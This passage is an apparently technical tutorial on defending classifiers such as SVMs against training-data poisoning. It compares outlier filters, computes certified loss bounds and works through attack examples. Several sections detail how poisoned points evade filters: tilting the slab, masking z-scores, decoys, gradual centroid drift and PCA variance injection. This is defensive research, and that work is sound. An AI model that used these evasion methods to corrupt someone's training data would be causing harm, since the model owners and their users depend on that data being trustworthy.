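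For 300 points the bound is $0.03 \times 10/0.01 = 30$, which adds nothing, because the penalty alone keeps the weights from moving that far. A model with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1 on every point, so its objective is 1. The trained model's objective is no higher, so its penalty is at most 1 and its weight vector has length at most $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$, or about 14. Schmidt-Thieme gives this argument in a set of lecture slides. Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues prove a tighter limit of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 10 here, in *Pegasos*. Two vectors of length at most 10 are at most 20 apart, so no attacker could move the weights by 30 even if the learner had no filter.

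(An SVM that divides by the new total number of points, as most do, gives almost the same figures: 0.101 for one point and 29.4 for 300.)

Combining the two limits shows when the bound is any use. It rules something out only if $G$ is below $2\sqrt{\lambda}/\varepsilon$. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by validation for each of their datasets, and at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ their choices give the following ceilings on input length:

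| Dataset | $\lambda$ | Bound is informative only if inputs are shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| IMDB | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| Enron | 0.09 | 20 |
| Dogfish | 1.10 | 70 |

The bound is loose because it assumes that all the poisoned points pull the model in the same direction at full strength and that only the penalty counteracts them. In practice the clean points counteract them too, so a useful estimate for a few hundred poisoned points has to take the actual clean data into account.

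Raising $\lambda$ tightens the bound, but a small change in the weight can still do a lot of harm. In the one-dimensional hinge example (100 clean points at 1 and −1), setting $\lambda = 10$ shrinks the clean weight to 0.1. One poisoned point at −200 then moves the weight to −0.005, which reverses the classifier. The weight has moved only 0.105, well within the bound of 0.2.

Koh and colleagues saw something similar on the Enron spam data. They built attacks for a learner with $\lambda = 0.09$ and varied the learner's actual $\lambda$ from 0.009 to 0.9. With a sphere filter, test error generally rose as regularisation became stronger. They argue that a heavily regularised model cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned points, so it fits the clean ones less well.

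### What a limit of 3 does to the hinge example

Without a filter, a single point more than 100 units out was enough to reverse the classifier in that example. Suppose the learner now discards every input larger than 3 and, to keep the sums simple, uses no regularisation. The attacker's best choice is $x = -3$ with label +1. With $k$ such points, the total hinge loss between $\theta = -1/3$ and $\theta = 1$ is

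$$100 + k + (3k - 100)\,\theta.$$

With 33 poisoned points, the loss still falls as $\theta$ rises, and the weight stays at 1. With 34, the loss rises with $\theta$, the weight drops to −1/3, and every clean point is misclassified. Without the filter, one poisoned point was enough to do this. A limit of 2 would raise the number needed from 34 to 51, and a limit of 1 would raise it to 101, which is more than the number of clean points.

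### Rules about valid input

The simplest filter checks whether an input is possible. Koh and colleagues require pixel values to stay within the valid range and word counts to be whole numbers, but let the features in Dogfish take any value. Steinhardt and colleagues mention a stricter rule for text that accepts only documents made up of licensed words. An attacker cannot loosen such rules by adding data.

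The whole-number rule can also make a poisoned input easier for a distance filter to catch. Without the rule, an attacker might spread a tiny amount, say 0.01, over each of 1,000 words, which gives an input with a squared length of 0.1. Real emails can't contain a hundredth of a word, so the attacker has to round, for instance by including each word once with a probability of 1%. The rounded input contains about ten words and has a squared length of about 10, which makes it about ten times as long as the original.

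These rules still allow the attacker many choices, and a valid list of word counts may not correspond to any grammatical sentence. A human reader would notice that, but Koh and colleagues assume there is too much data for anyone to read.

### Five ways to score a point

The other detectors score each point and discard the highest-scoring points. In the table, $\mu_y$ is the average input of class $y$. The formulas follow Koh and colleagues, who tested all five detectors.

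| Filter | Score of a point $(x, y)$ | What the learner computes from the data first |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$ | the two class averages |
| Slab | $\lvert (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y) \rvert$ | the two class averages |
| Training loss | $\ell(\theta_0; x, y)$ | a model $\theta_0$ trained on all the data, unfiltered |
| Subspace | $\lVert x - VV^\top x \rVert$ | the main directions of the data, the columns of $V$ |
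| Nearest neighbour | distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour | nothing, but it keeps every point |

A made-up dataset shows how differently the detectors behave. Each input has three coordinates. In the positive class, the first coordinate varies evenly between 1 and 3, the second between −10 and 10, and the third is always 0. The negative class is the same except that its first coordinate runs from −3 to −1. The class averages are (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), and the weights (1, 0, 0) classify all of these points with zero loss. Each detector's limit is the highest score it gives to any of the several thousand clean points. An attacker then adds points with label +1. Scores in bold exceed the limit.

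| Added point | Sphere | Slab | Loss | Subspace | 5th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Limit* | *10.05* | *4* | *0* | *0* | *below 1* |
| (2, 50, 0) | **50** | 0 | 0 | 0 | **40** |
| (−2, 0, 0) | 4 | **16** | **3** | 0 | below 1 |
| (2, 0, 9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | **9** | **9** |
| (2, 0, 9), six copies | 9 | 0 | 0 | **9** | 0 |

The sphere filter removes the first point because it is far from its class average. It keeps the second, a typical negative example with the wrong label, because the clean data spreads so widely along the second coordinate that the radius has to be large. The sphere score is the only one of the five that limits an input's length regardless of what else the attacker adds. A point within $r$ of its class average has length at most $\|\mu_y\| + r$, which is the value of $G$ to use in the displacement bound.

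The slab filter removes the mislabelled point because it measures distance only along the line between the class averages, the direction that matters for telling the classes apart. For the same reason, it keeps (2, 50, 0) and even (2, 5000000, 0). The filter's score is that distance multiplied by the gap between the averages, so the mislabelled point scores 16 after moving 4 units.

The training-loss filter accepts and rejects the same points as the slab here. Koh and colleagues describe the two as conceptually similar for a linear model, except that the loss filter learns the relevant direction and the slab takes it from the averages. The learned direction can be wrong. When one point at −200 took over the model in the hinge example, that point had a loss of 0 and every clean point had a loss of 1.005, so a filter that discarded the highest losses would have removed clean data and kept the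 poison.

The subspace filter assumes that clean data varies in relatively few directions and measures how much of an input lies outside them. Koh and colleagues used the smallest number of directions that left at most 5% of the data's total squared length unexplained. The filter catches points that use directions the clean data does not, which the sphere and the slab both miss in the third row. It doesn't limit how far a point can lie along the main directions, and its formula doesn't use the label.

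The nearest-neighbour filter, with $k = 5$ in the experiments, removes isolated points. Six identical copies of a poisoned point get past it, because each copy has five neighbours at distance zero. A rule against duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

### Which detectors earned their place

Koh and colleagues tested how much each detector contributed against an attack designed to get past all of them. The attack places its points at two locations, one for each class. Both locations are within the sphere and slab limits, and crowding the points together is meant to get them past the other three detectors.

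They call the sphere filter essential because, without a limit on distance, the attacker can change the model arbitrarily. This conclusion comes from the mathematics and from earlier unfiltered attacks, and it carries less weight for MNIST-1-7, where the pixel range already limits an input's length. The slab filter lowered the error the attack caused by a few percentage points on every dataset they attacked. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error on Dogfish reached 8% without the slab and 5% with it. On MNIST-1-7, the error reached 4% without the slab, and the attack had no appreciable effect with it.

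The training-loss filter reduced the error on Enron by a few points, largely because of rounding. When the attack rounded a word count of 0.01 up to 1 and the word had a large weight, the poisoned email could have a high loss. The subspace and nearest-neighbour filters made almost no difference.

That result applies to attackers who coordinate their points. A nearest-neighbour filter may work well against one strange uploaded file or scattered nonsense from a broken sensor, because those points don't have five near-identical neighbours. A learner defending against deliberate poisoning should start with the sphere and slab and treat the other detectors as extras.

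### Where to draw the line

A learner can set the threshold to remove a fixed share of each class, such as the 5% in Koh and colleagues' experiments or the 30% in Steinhardt and colleagues' illustration. Alternatively, it can fix a radius in advance and remove every point outside it.

Removing a fixed share of the points is easy on any dataset, because nobody has to know what a normal distance is. But the filter removes points even when nobody has attacked. On Enron, a 5% share is about 207 emails. With 124 poisoned emails added, the filter removes about 213, so at least 89 of them are genuine, however good the detector is. If the attack is larger than the share, the filter can't remove it all. With 10,000 clean points, 3,000 poisoned ones and a 5% threshold, at least 2,350 poisoned points remain.

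An attacker can also use up the filter's removal quota with decoys. Suppose a class has 1,000 clean points and the attacker adds 30, of which 20 are decoys placed very far away. The filter removes 51 points, including the 20 decoys. If the other ten poisoned points sit just inside the boundary, the filter removes 31 clean points instead of 50, and the boundary moves out from the 95th percentile of the clean data to about the 97th.

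A fixed radius is immune to decoys and removes nothing from a clean dataset that fits inside it. But the learner needs trustworthy data to choose the radius, and the choice can go out of date. If customers start writing longer emails, a radius that once removed 1% of emails might remove 10%. The learner also needs a new radius whenever a change in preprocessing rescales the features.

In both cases it makes sense to set the threshold for each class separately. If spam varies much more than legitimate mail, a single threshold would remove mostly spam. About 30% of the Enron training emails are spam, so removing 5% of each class takes out roughly 62 spam emails and 145 legitimate ones.

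Combining filters can remove more data than using one alone. A sphere filter and a slab filter that each remove 5% of the data can together remove up to 10%, and if each removes 30%, they can together remove up to 60%.

### What the model loses with the genuine outliers

Both main papers on these filters leave the harm from discarding clean data out of their calculations. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the learner keeps all of its clean data, and argue that this is close enough to the truth if the filter is not too aggressive. Koh and colleagues make the same assumption when they design their attacks. They point out that it favours the defender, because an attacker might place points so that the filter discards especially useful clean data.

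Average accuracy often hardly changes. *CleanML* (2019), a study of how data cleaning affects classifiers, found that cleaning outliers mostly had an insignificant effect on performance. The effect varied greatly by dataset, and most of the harmful cases came from a single one, a credit dataset. The more aggressive detectors helped more often than a simple rule based on standard deviations, and they also hurt more often. (The study included methods that repair an outlying value and keep the record, so it is only indirect evidence about deleting records.)

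However, average error can stay low even if the filter removes a small group entirely. Suppose 60 of the 4,137 Enron emails came from a branch office that writes in another language. A filter that removes 5% of the emails, or about 207, could discard all 60. If the model then misclassified half the mail from that office, the overall error would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Different detectors remove different genuine points. A training-loss filter removes hard cases. Misclassified points have the highest hinge losses, so if the first model gets more than 5% of a class wrong, a 5% threshold removes only misclassified points. Some may be poisoned or mislabelled, but others are the unusual examples the model had most to learn from. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested this kind of filtering on neural networks under targeted attack. Dropping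 the highest-loss examples removed many clean images and failed to eliminate the poisoned images that made the attack work.

### Whose data the filter removes

Filtering points by their distance from the class average can remove a disproportionate share of a small group. Suppose 90% of a class lies close to 0 and the other 10% close to 4. The average is about 0.4, so majority points are about 0.4 from it and minority points about 3.6. A filter that removes the farthest 5% of the class therefore deletes half of the minority and none of the majority. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be about 2 and both would be equally far from it.

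*FairOD* (2020) also reports that as one group became smaller relative to the other, its outlier scores rose and the detector flagged its members comparatively more often. The general reason, according to *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020), is that what counts as mainstream behaviour tends to reflect the majority. Both papers focus mainly on people whom a detector singles out for scrutiny, such as a police stop or a higher insurance quote. A training filter causes a different harm, because the model never learns from the people the filter excludes.

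This pattern does not appear in every dataset. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, examined which records common error detectors flagged in five research datasets. An earlier version of the paper reports that missing values were more common among historically disadvantaged groups, but that poor data quality in general was not associated with sex, race or age. For a detector to flag a group disproportionately, the group has to differ from the majority in the features the detector uses, and in many datasets it may not. Measurement is therefore needed to tell whether a particular filter has this problem.

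*Picket* (2020), which presents a system for filtering corrupted records out of tables, offers a simple measure. For each group $\mathcal{G}$, it computes the share of clean records that survive:

$$\gamma_{\mathcal{G}} = \frac{N_{\mathcal{G}}^{\text{kept}}}{N_{\mathcal{G}}^{\text{clean}}}.$$

When Picket filtered two demographic datasets, the shares of majority and minority records it kept differed by less than 0.05 for most of the sensitive attributes. This gap should be judged against how much the filter removes. If a filter keeps 97% of majority records and 93% of minority records, the gap is 0.04, but the minority loses records at more than twice the rate (7% versus 3%).

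The measure requires data that the learner knows to be clean. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), most filtering defences need only the training data, and a few also need a clean validation set. Without trusted records, however, the learner can't tell how many of the discarded points were genuine. With them, it can apply the filter at several thresholds and record the share kept in each class, each source and each group of interest. Estimates for small groups are imprecise. If the filter keeps 36 of 40 records, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%.

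The learner can then train once with the filter and once without it, and compare each group's errors on unfiltered held-out data. If the held-out data is filtered too, it will lack the same kinds of unusual cases as the filtered training set, and the filtered model will look better than it is.

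## Fitting the filter to data that may already be poisoned

The sphere and slab filters use class averages, which the learner usually has to compute from the same data it is filtering. A filter fitted this way is called data-dependent, and poisoned points can distort it before it scores them. An oracle filter uses the true class averages instead. Nobody can build one in practice, but comparing it with a data-dependent filter shows how much damage comes from the distorted averages.

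### How outliers hide themselves

A common rule flags any value whose z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations, is more than three. An extreme value lowers its own z-score because it shifts the average towards itself and increases the standard deviation. The tutorial *Use median absolute deviation instead of z-score to detect outliers* (2019) gives an example with nine scores, eight of them small and one of 1,000. The z-score of 1,000 is only 2.67, so the rule doesn't flag it.

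In a set of $n$ points, no z-score can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, a limit that the website Statistics By Jim also gives. The limit is 2.67 for nine points, 2.85 for ten and 3.02 for eleven, so the three-standard-deviation rule can never flag a point in a set of ten, however extreme it is.

In larger datasets, several outliers can hide each other. Suppose $n-k$ clean points lie at 0 and $k$ poisoned points lie at $M$. The average is $kM/n$, which puts each poisoned point at a distance of $M(n-k)/n$ from it. The standard deviation is $M\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$. Dividing one by the other gives

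$$z = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}.$$

The distance $M$ cancels out, so ten poisoned points among 100 have a z-score of exactly 3 whether they lie at 5 or at five million, and any spread among the clean points lowers that score. Since $\varepsilon = k/(n-k)$, the score equals $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so an attacker with a poisoning fraction above one ninth, or about 11%, can place identical points at any distance without triggering the rule.

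Statisticians call this effect masking. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes a classical test for a single outlier and recommends other tests if there may be more. One of these needs an upper bound on the number of outliers, and NIST warns that specifying too few can cause masking. A learner under attack doesn't know how many outliers its data contains.

### Why the filter needs a second pass

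A filter that discards a fixed share of the farthest points catches a lone outlier, because it uses only the ranking of the distances. Suppose 100 clean points lie between −1 and 1 and average 0, and an attacker adds one point at a million. The average moves to about 9,901. Every clean point is then about 9,901 from the average, but the poisoned point is about 990,000 away, so it is the farthest and the filter discards it. Koh and colleagues give this as the reason a single distant point cannot move the average arbitrarily far after filtering.

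However, the filter computes the average before it discards anything. An attacker can exploit this by adding two points to the same clean data, one at 10,100 and one at 100. The average of all 102 points is then 100, so the poisoned point at 100 is at distance zero from the average. A filter that discards the farthest 5% removes the point at 10,100 and the four clean points nearest to −1, and keeps the point at 100.

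The learner can fix this by recomputing the average from the remaining points. The new average is about 1, so the point at 100 is about 99 away, while no clean point is much more than 2 away. A second pass therefore removes the point at 100, which a learner that filters only once would train on.

### True averages compared with poisoned ones

Steinhardt and colleagues compared an oracle filter with a data-dependent one. Both filters combined a sphere with a slab. The attacker could add 30% poisoned data, or 3,902 images on MNIST-1-7 and 540 on Dogfish.

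| Dataset | Error without poisoning | Worst attack on the oracle filter | Approximate limit for any attack on the oracle filter | Attack on the data-dependent filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | at most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | at most 4% | 10% | 22% |

The hinge loss also rose with the data-dependent filter, from 0.03 to 0.69 on MNIST-1-7 and from 0.05 to 0.59 on Dogfish. The errors of 40% and 22% come from particular attacks, so a better attack might do more harm.

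### How the attack turns the slab

The slab filter is the weak point, because an attacker who moves one class average changes the direction in which it measures distance.

Suppose the true averages are (2, 0) for the positive class and (−2, 0) for the negative class, and the correct boundary is the vertical line where the first coordinate is 0. The sphere has a radius of 5, and the limit on the slab score is 4. With the true averages, a positive point's slab score is four times its horizontal distance from (2, 0). The filter therefore rejects every positive point with a first coordinate below 1, so any poisoned positive point that passes is on the correct side of the boundary.

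Now the learner computes the averages from the data. The two classes are equally large and the attacker labels all its points positive, so at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ they make up 37.5% of the positive class. The attacker puts them all at (−4, 5.29), well beyond the negative average:

1. The positive average moves from (2, 0) to (−0.25, 1.98).
2. The line between the averages was horizontal and now slopes upwards at about 49 degrees.
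3. The poisoned points lie at right angles to this line as seen from the new positive average, so their slab score is 0. With the true averages it was 24.
4. They are 5 units from the new average, so the sphere accepts them too. They were 8 units from the old one.

The tilted slab also rejects any clean point whose first coordinate is within 1 of its true class average and whose second coordinate is more than about 2.9 from zero.

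Steinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in their attack on real data. The attack placed nearly all the poisoned points at one location. This moved the class average, rotated the slab and let the points lie far outside the original feasible set.

### Why small poisoning fractions do much less

An average is a balance point. If $m$ clean points have an average at distance $\delta$ on one side, then $k$ poisoned points on the other side have to balance them. When the sphere keeps each poisoned point within $r$ of the computed average, this means

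$$m\delta \le kr, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \le \frac{k}{m}\,r.$$

The average can move by at most the radius times the number of poisoned points per clean point in that class. The next table applies this limit to the two-dimensional example. The last column gives the lowest first coordinate a poisoned positive point can have if the attacker puts all the poisoned points in one place.

| Averages used | Poisoned points per clean positive point | Furthest the average can move | Lowest first coordinate |
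|---|---|---|---|
| True | any number | 0 | 1.0 |
| Computed, $\varepsilon$ = 3% | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Computed, $\varepsilon$ = 5% | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Computed, $\varepsilon$ = 30% | 0.60 | 3.0 | −5.6 |

At 3% and 5%, the poisoned points can move somewhat farther but can't cross the boundary. At 30%, they can go far past the negative average.

The results on real data agree. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with data-dependent filters when $\varepsilon$ was 5% or less. On MNIST-1-7, the highest training loss in that range was 0.12, which limits the test error to roughly 12%. For the oracle filter, they computed a stronger guarantee of 7%, even with six times as much poisoning.

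Koh and colleagues tested attacks with at most 3% poisoned data and found that the class averages barely moved. Attacks computed against a fixed filter, fitted to the clean data, were still effective. Updating the filter as the attack developed made the attack only slightly stronger. Protecting the averages therefore removes only a small part of the danger at these fractions.

The overall poisoning fraction can understate the poisoning in a small class. About 1,240 of the Enron training emails are spam. If an attacker labels all 124 permitted emails as spam, that class has one poisoned email for every ten clean ones, although the overall fraction is 3%.

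### Dragging the average step by step

Many systems retrain as new data arrives, which gives an attacker repeated chances to move the filter. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a detector that accepts a point if it lies within a radius $r$ of a running average, then updates the average with that point. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious point that starts outside the radius.

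The attacker's best strategy is to place each new point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious point. Each point shifts the average slightly, which moves the edge, so the attacker can place the next point a little further. How quickly this works depends on what the detector does with old data. The table shows the movement, in radii, after $i$ poisoned points for a detector that starts with $n$ points.

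| Detector | Movement of the average | Points to move it 1 radius, $n$ = 1,000 | Points to move it 3 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all data | at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ | about 1,720 | about 19,100 |
| Keeps a fixed number $n$ | $i/n$ | 1,000 | 3,000 |

If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less, and the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the average. A fixed window drops old data so that the detector can follow real changes, but then the effort grows only in proportion to the distance. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored point most similar to each new one, hoping to preserve variety in the window. In simulations the average still moved at a steady rate, and faster in higher dimensions.

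These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ and the rest is clean, the expected movement of the average never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. This is the same limit as in the balance argument, because $\nu/(1-\nu)$ is the number of poisoned points per clean point. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, the limit is about 0.05 radii.

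Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of web exploit against a detector trained on real web requests. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so the theory predicted that an attacker would need to control about 5% to 15% of the traffic. For one exploit, the predicted share was 15.2%, and the simulated attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

They also analyse a defence in which the operator monitors the false-alarm rate and can stop the updates once it passes a threshold, which was 0.5% in their experiments. The rate rises during an attack because the accepted region leaves out some legitimate requests as it moves towards the attacker's target. The operator can also hold new data back, for example for 24 hours, and measure the rate before using the data to update the detector.

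Limiting each account's share of the data has a similar effect to limiting $\nu$, as long as the attacker can't open many accounts. The attacker here wanted to get one request past a detector, but one who wants to ruin a classifier may not need to move the average at all.

### Making an unusual direction look normal

The main directions that the subspace filter learns are easier to distort than an average, because a point's influence on them grows with the square of its length.

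A dataset of 1,000 clean points, each of length 10, has a total squared length of 100,000. If an attacker adds one point of length 100 in a direction that no clean point uses, that point contributes 10,000, or 9% of the new total. With the 5% limit on unexplained squared length that Koh and colleagues used, the filter has to include the new direction, so the poisoned point gets a score of zero. Fifty-three poisoned points of length 10, all in the same unused direction, would have the same effect.

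*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on a detector of this kind, using traffic data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs. The detector learned four main directions from one week of traffic and flagged traffic outside them the next week. The attacker controlled one hub and wanted to hide a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. During the training week, the attacker sent junk traffic along the route planned for the attack, and sent more when the hub was already busy, so that large swings on that route later looked normal to the detector.

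The detector missed 4% of the attacks without poisoning, and 24% when the junk raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. Using more than four directions didn't help.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested three poisoning schemes against this type of detector and developed a defence. The defence estimates the main directions with a method that gives extreme values less influence. The new detector resisted the poisoning and raised fewer false alarms than the original when both were trained on poisoned data.

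### Medians and repeated trimming

A median can replace the average in the same way. The tutorial with the nine scores recommends measuring each value's distance from the median and dividing it by the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation. Suppose 90 clean values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and ten poisoned values lie at a million. The median is about 0.11 and the median absolute deviation about 0.56, so each poisoned value scores about 1.8 million, compared with an ordinary z-score of 3.

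Medians protect much less against a large group of moderately unusual points. If the data has many independent, normally distributed features of equal spread, an attacker can place every poisoned point above the median in every feature while staying within $r$, the typical distance of a clean point from the average. With 0.06 poisoned points per clean point, the feature-by-feature median moves by about $0.075r$, while the ordinary average moves by at most $0.06r$ if a sphere filter of radius $r$ has removed the more distant points. With 0.6 poisoned points per clean point, the median moves by about $0.84r$ and the average by at most $0.6r$. So switching to medians after sphere filtering can make the centre slightly easier to move.

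Medians also work badly on text. Most words appear in fewer than half of the emails in a class, so their median count is zero. The median email of each class then contains only a few very common words, which gives the slab little information for separating spam from legitimate mail. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, avoids this problem because it doesn't treat each word separately, but a coordinated group of poisoned points can still shift it.

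Repeated trimming turns the second pass into a loop that fits the detector, discards the farthest points, and refits. It works well against decoys that hide other poisoned points. But if each round discards 5% of the remaining points, ten rounds discard about 40% of the data, so the learner needs a rule for stopping. A rule that discards only points more than three standard deviations from the mean stops by itself, but if ten of 100 points are identical outliers, it removes nothing in the first round and stops there.

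The loop can also remove the wrong points. In the example with the tilted slab, the poisoned points had a slab score of 0 while many clean points exceeded the limit, so trimming by slab score would remove clean points first. Trimming by training loss has a similar weakness, because an attacker can choose points that the poisoned model fits well, as Koh and colleagues show. Methods that measure how the points vary together, and not only where their centre is, can detect some groups of poisoned points that trimming misses.

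### Examples that someone has verified

A learner with a small, trusted clean sample can compute the filter's class averages from that sample alone. The attacker then can't influence the filter, but the small sample introduces random error. If a typical clean point lies at distance $r$ from its class average, the average of $m$ trusted points is typically about $r/\sqrt{m}$ from the true average.

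This error can be compared with the most that poisoning can do. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$ with equal classes, poisoned points inside the sphere move an average by at most $0.06r$, and a trusted sample needs about 280 points per class to match that. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the poisoned average can be off by $0.6r$, and three trusted points per class do about as well. Trusted samples are therefore most valuable under heavy poisoning. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to small samples, because the attacker chooses the direction of its own shift but can't choose the direction of random error.)

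The sample also has to be clean. One bad point in 100 has little effect on a class average if it lies at an ordinary distance, but some other detectors are far more fragile. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Zeng and colleagues in which five neural-network defences that rely on trusted samples all failed when less than 1% of the sample was poisoned. In the same research, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had subtly altered pixels but correct labels.

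Han and colleagues propose using verified poisoned examples as well as clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, their filter needs only 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two verified poisoned ones. A neural network trained on a different dataset converts every image into a list of features. The filter then compares each unverified image with the 22 verified ones, gives the most similar ones the most weight, and discards the image if the poisoned examples have at least half of the total weight.

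In tests against three targeted attacks that each used 500 poisoned images, the filter on average found at least 480 of them and discarded between 769 and 995 images in total, at most 2% of the data. After filtering, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials, whereas without a defence two of the three had succeeded in 75% to 100%. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the filter found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

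The number of clean images wrongly discarded depended heavily on how the clean examples were chosen. The filter discarded about 180 to 220 when the examples came from every class, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were picked at random regardless of class.

Finding the first two poisoned images may take the most work. Poisoned images made up 1% of the data, so someone inspecting images at random would have to check about 200 to find two, and would have to recognise both. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the clean set, or if an attacker designs its points to evade this filter. They suggest that an attacker could make its poisoned images less alike, though this would probably weaken the attack. Their experiments cover targeted attacks and backdoors on images, so they don't show how well the method would protect overall accuracy.

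### Filters fitted to older data

A learner without verified examples may have data from before anyone had a reason to attack. Later poisoning can't affect a filter fitted to that data, so the filter behaves much like an oracle filter as long as the true averages stay the same. In network security the averages change, so Kloft and Laskov studied detectors that keep updating.

Old data also doesn't protect against an attacker who started early. Rubinstein and colleagues tested a version of their attack in which the junk traffic increased gradually over several weeks, so each retrained detector learned from data that was already slightly poisoned. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection.

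If the operator compared each week's traffic only with the week before, they would see 5% growth every time. A fixed snapshot from before the attack would let them see that traffic had grown 16% by the third week, but they would still have to find out whether the extra traffic came from an attacker or from new customers.

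## Computing the worst loss the filter still allows

Steinhardt and colleagues use the clean data, the feasible set $F$ and the poisoning fraction $\varepsilon$ to compute an approximate upper limit on the test loss under any attack. The main form of the calculation covers a fixed filter, such as an oracle filter, whose boundary the attacker can't move.

### From the worst test loss to the minimax loss

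The aim is to limit the highest test loss that any attack can cause, $\max_{D_p} \mathbf{L}(\hat\theta)$, where $\mathbf{L}$ is the test loss and $\hat\theta$ is the model that results from filtering and training. Computing this exactly is usually out of reach, because every possible attack leads to a different trained model. Steinhardt and colleagues replace it with a simpler quantity in three steps:

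1. They replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training points.
2. They add the loss on the poisoned points that pass the filter. A loss is never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. They assume that the learner trains on all the clean points, although in reality the filter removes some of them.

The learner now minimises the same total that the attacker is trying to raise, which gives

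$$\max_{D_p} \mathbf{L}(\hat\theta)\ \lesssim\ \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\,L(\theta;\ D_c \cup D_p)\ =\ M.$$

Here $L(\theta; S)$ is the sum of the losses over the set $S$, and $n$ is the number of clean points. The minimax loss $M$ is the highest training loss an attacker can force with points the filter accepts, when the learner chooses $\theta$ to minimize that loss.

Using the training loss in place of the test loss could fail if the model overfits. An attacker who has seen the clean training points might find poison that leaves the model accurate on those points but poor on new ones. A cap on the weights limits this. If $\|\theta\| \le \rho$ and no input is longer than $R$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the two losses differ by at most

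$$\rho R\left(\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)$$

for every model under the cap at once, including any model the attacker can bring about. For MNIST-1-7 and a probability of 95%, this is about $0.028\,\rho R$. The product $\rho R$ is the largest score that any such model can give. If scores can reach 10, the margin is 0.28, which is too wide to be useful, so in practice it is worth measuring the test loss as well.

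Adding the loss on the poisoned points always leaves a valid upper bound, and it raises the bound only a little if the trained model fits those points well. If the model fits them poorly, the bound includes a large loss that affects no real user.

Assuming that the learner keeps all its clean data can make $M$ too low. Suppose a filter removes 5% of the clean points and the trained model then has an average loss of 2 on them, which adds 0.1 to the clean loss. A model trained on those points might have fitted them, so $M$ could leave out most of that 0.1.

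### One bound for every attack

In $M$ the attacker moves first and the learner responds. Reversing the order gives an upper bound on $M$, because moving second is an advantage. A small game with two attacks and two models shows this:

| Combined loss | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The loss is 0.1 if the attacker commits first, because the learner can then pick the better model. It rises to 0.3 if the learner commits first and the attacker responds with the more damaging attack.

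Reversing the order also makes the attacker's problem much easier to solve. Once the model is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss regardless of where the others are. The attacker can therefore do no better than put all $\varepsilon n$ points at the accepted location with the highest loss. The result is

$$M\ \le\ \min_\theta U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

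In words, $U(\theta)$ is the average clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss of any accepted point.

For any model $\theta$ the learner could have chosen, $U(\theta)$ bounds the trained model's combined loss on the clean and poisoned points under every attack that passes the filter. The combined loss of $\theta$ itself is at most $U(\theta)$, because no poisoned point can have a higher loss than the maximum used in $U(\theta)$. Training finds the model with the lowest combined loss, so the trained model's combined loss is also at most $U(\theta)$. A poor choice of $\theta$ only makes the bound loose. With all weights at zero, for example, every point has a hinge loss of 1 and the bound is $1 + \varepsilon$, which is too high to be useful.

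Suppose a spam classifier has an average clean loss of 0.03, and no email that the filter accepts has a loss above 2. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$ the bound is

$$0.03 + 0.03 \times 2 = 0.09.$$

If the three approximations hold, no attack of this size can push the test loss above 0.09. Every misclassified email has a hinge loss of at least 1, so this also limits the test error to 9%.

The model with the lowest bound depends on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the same classifier gives a bound of 0.63. Another classifier with smaller weights might have a clean loss of 0.10 and a largest accepted loss of 1.2. Its bound is higher than the first classifier's at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ (0.136) but lower at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ (0.46).

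### Searching for the lowest bound

Steinhardt and colleagues lower $U(\theta)$ with an algorithm that alternates between attacking and training:

1. Start with all the weights at zero.
2. Find the accepted point with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to a list.
3. Calculate $U$ for the current model, and keep the value if it is the lowest so far.
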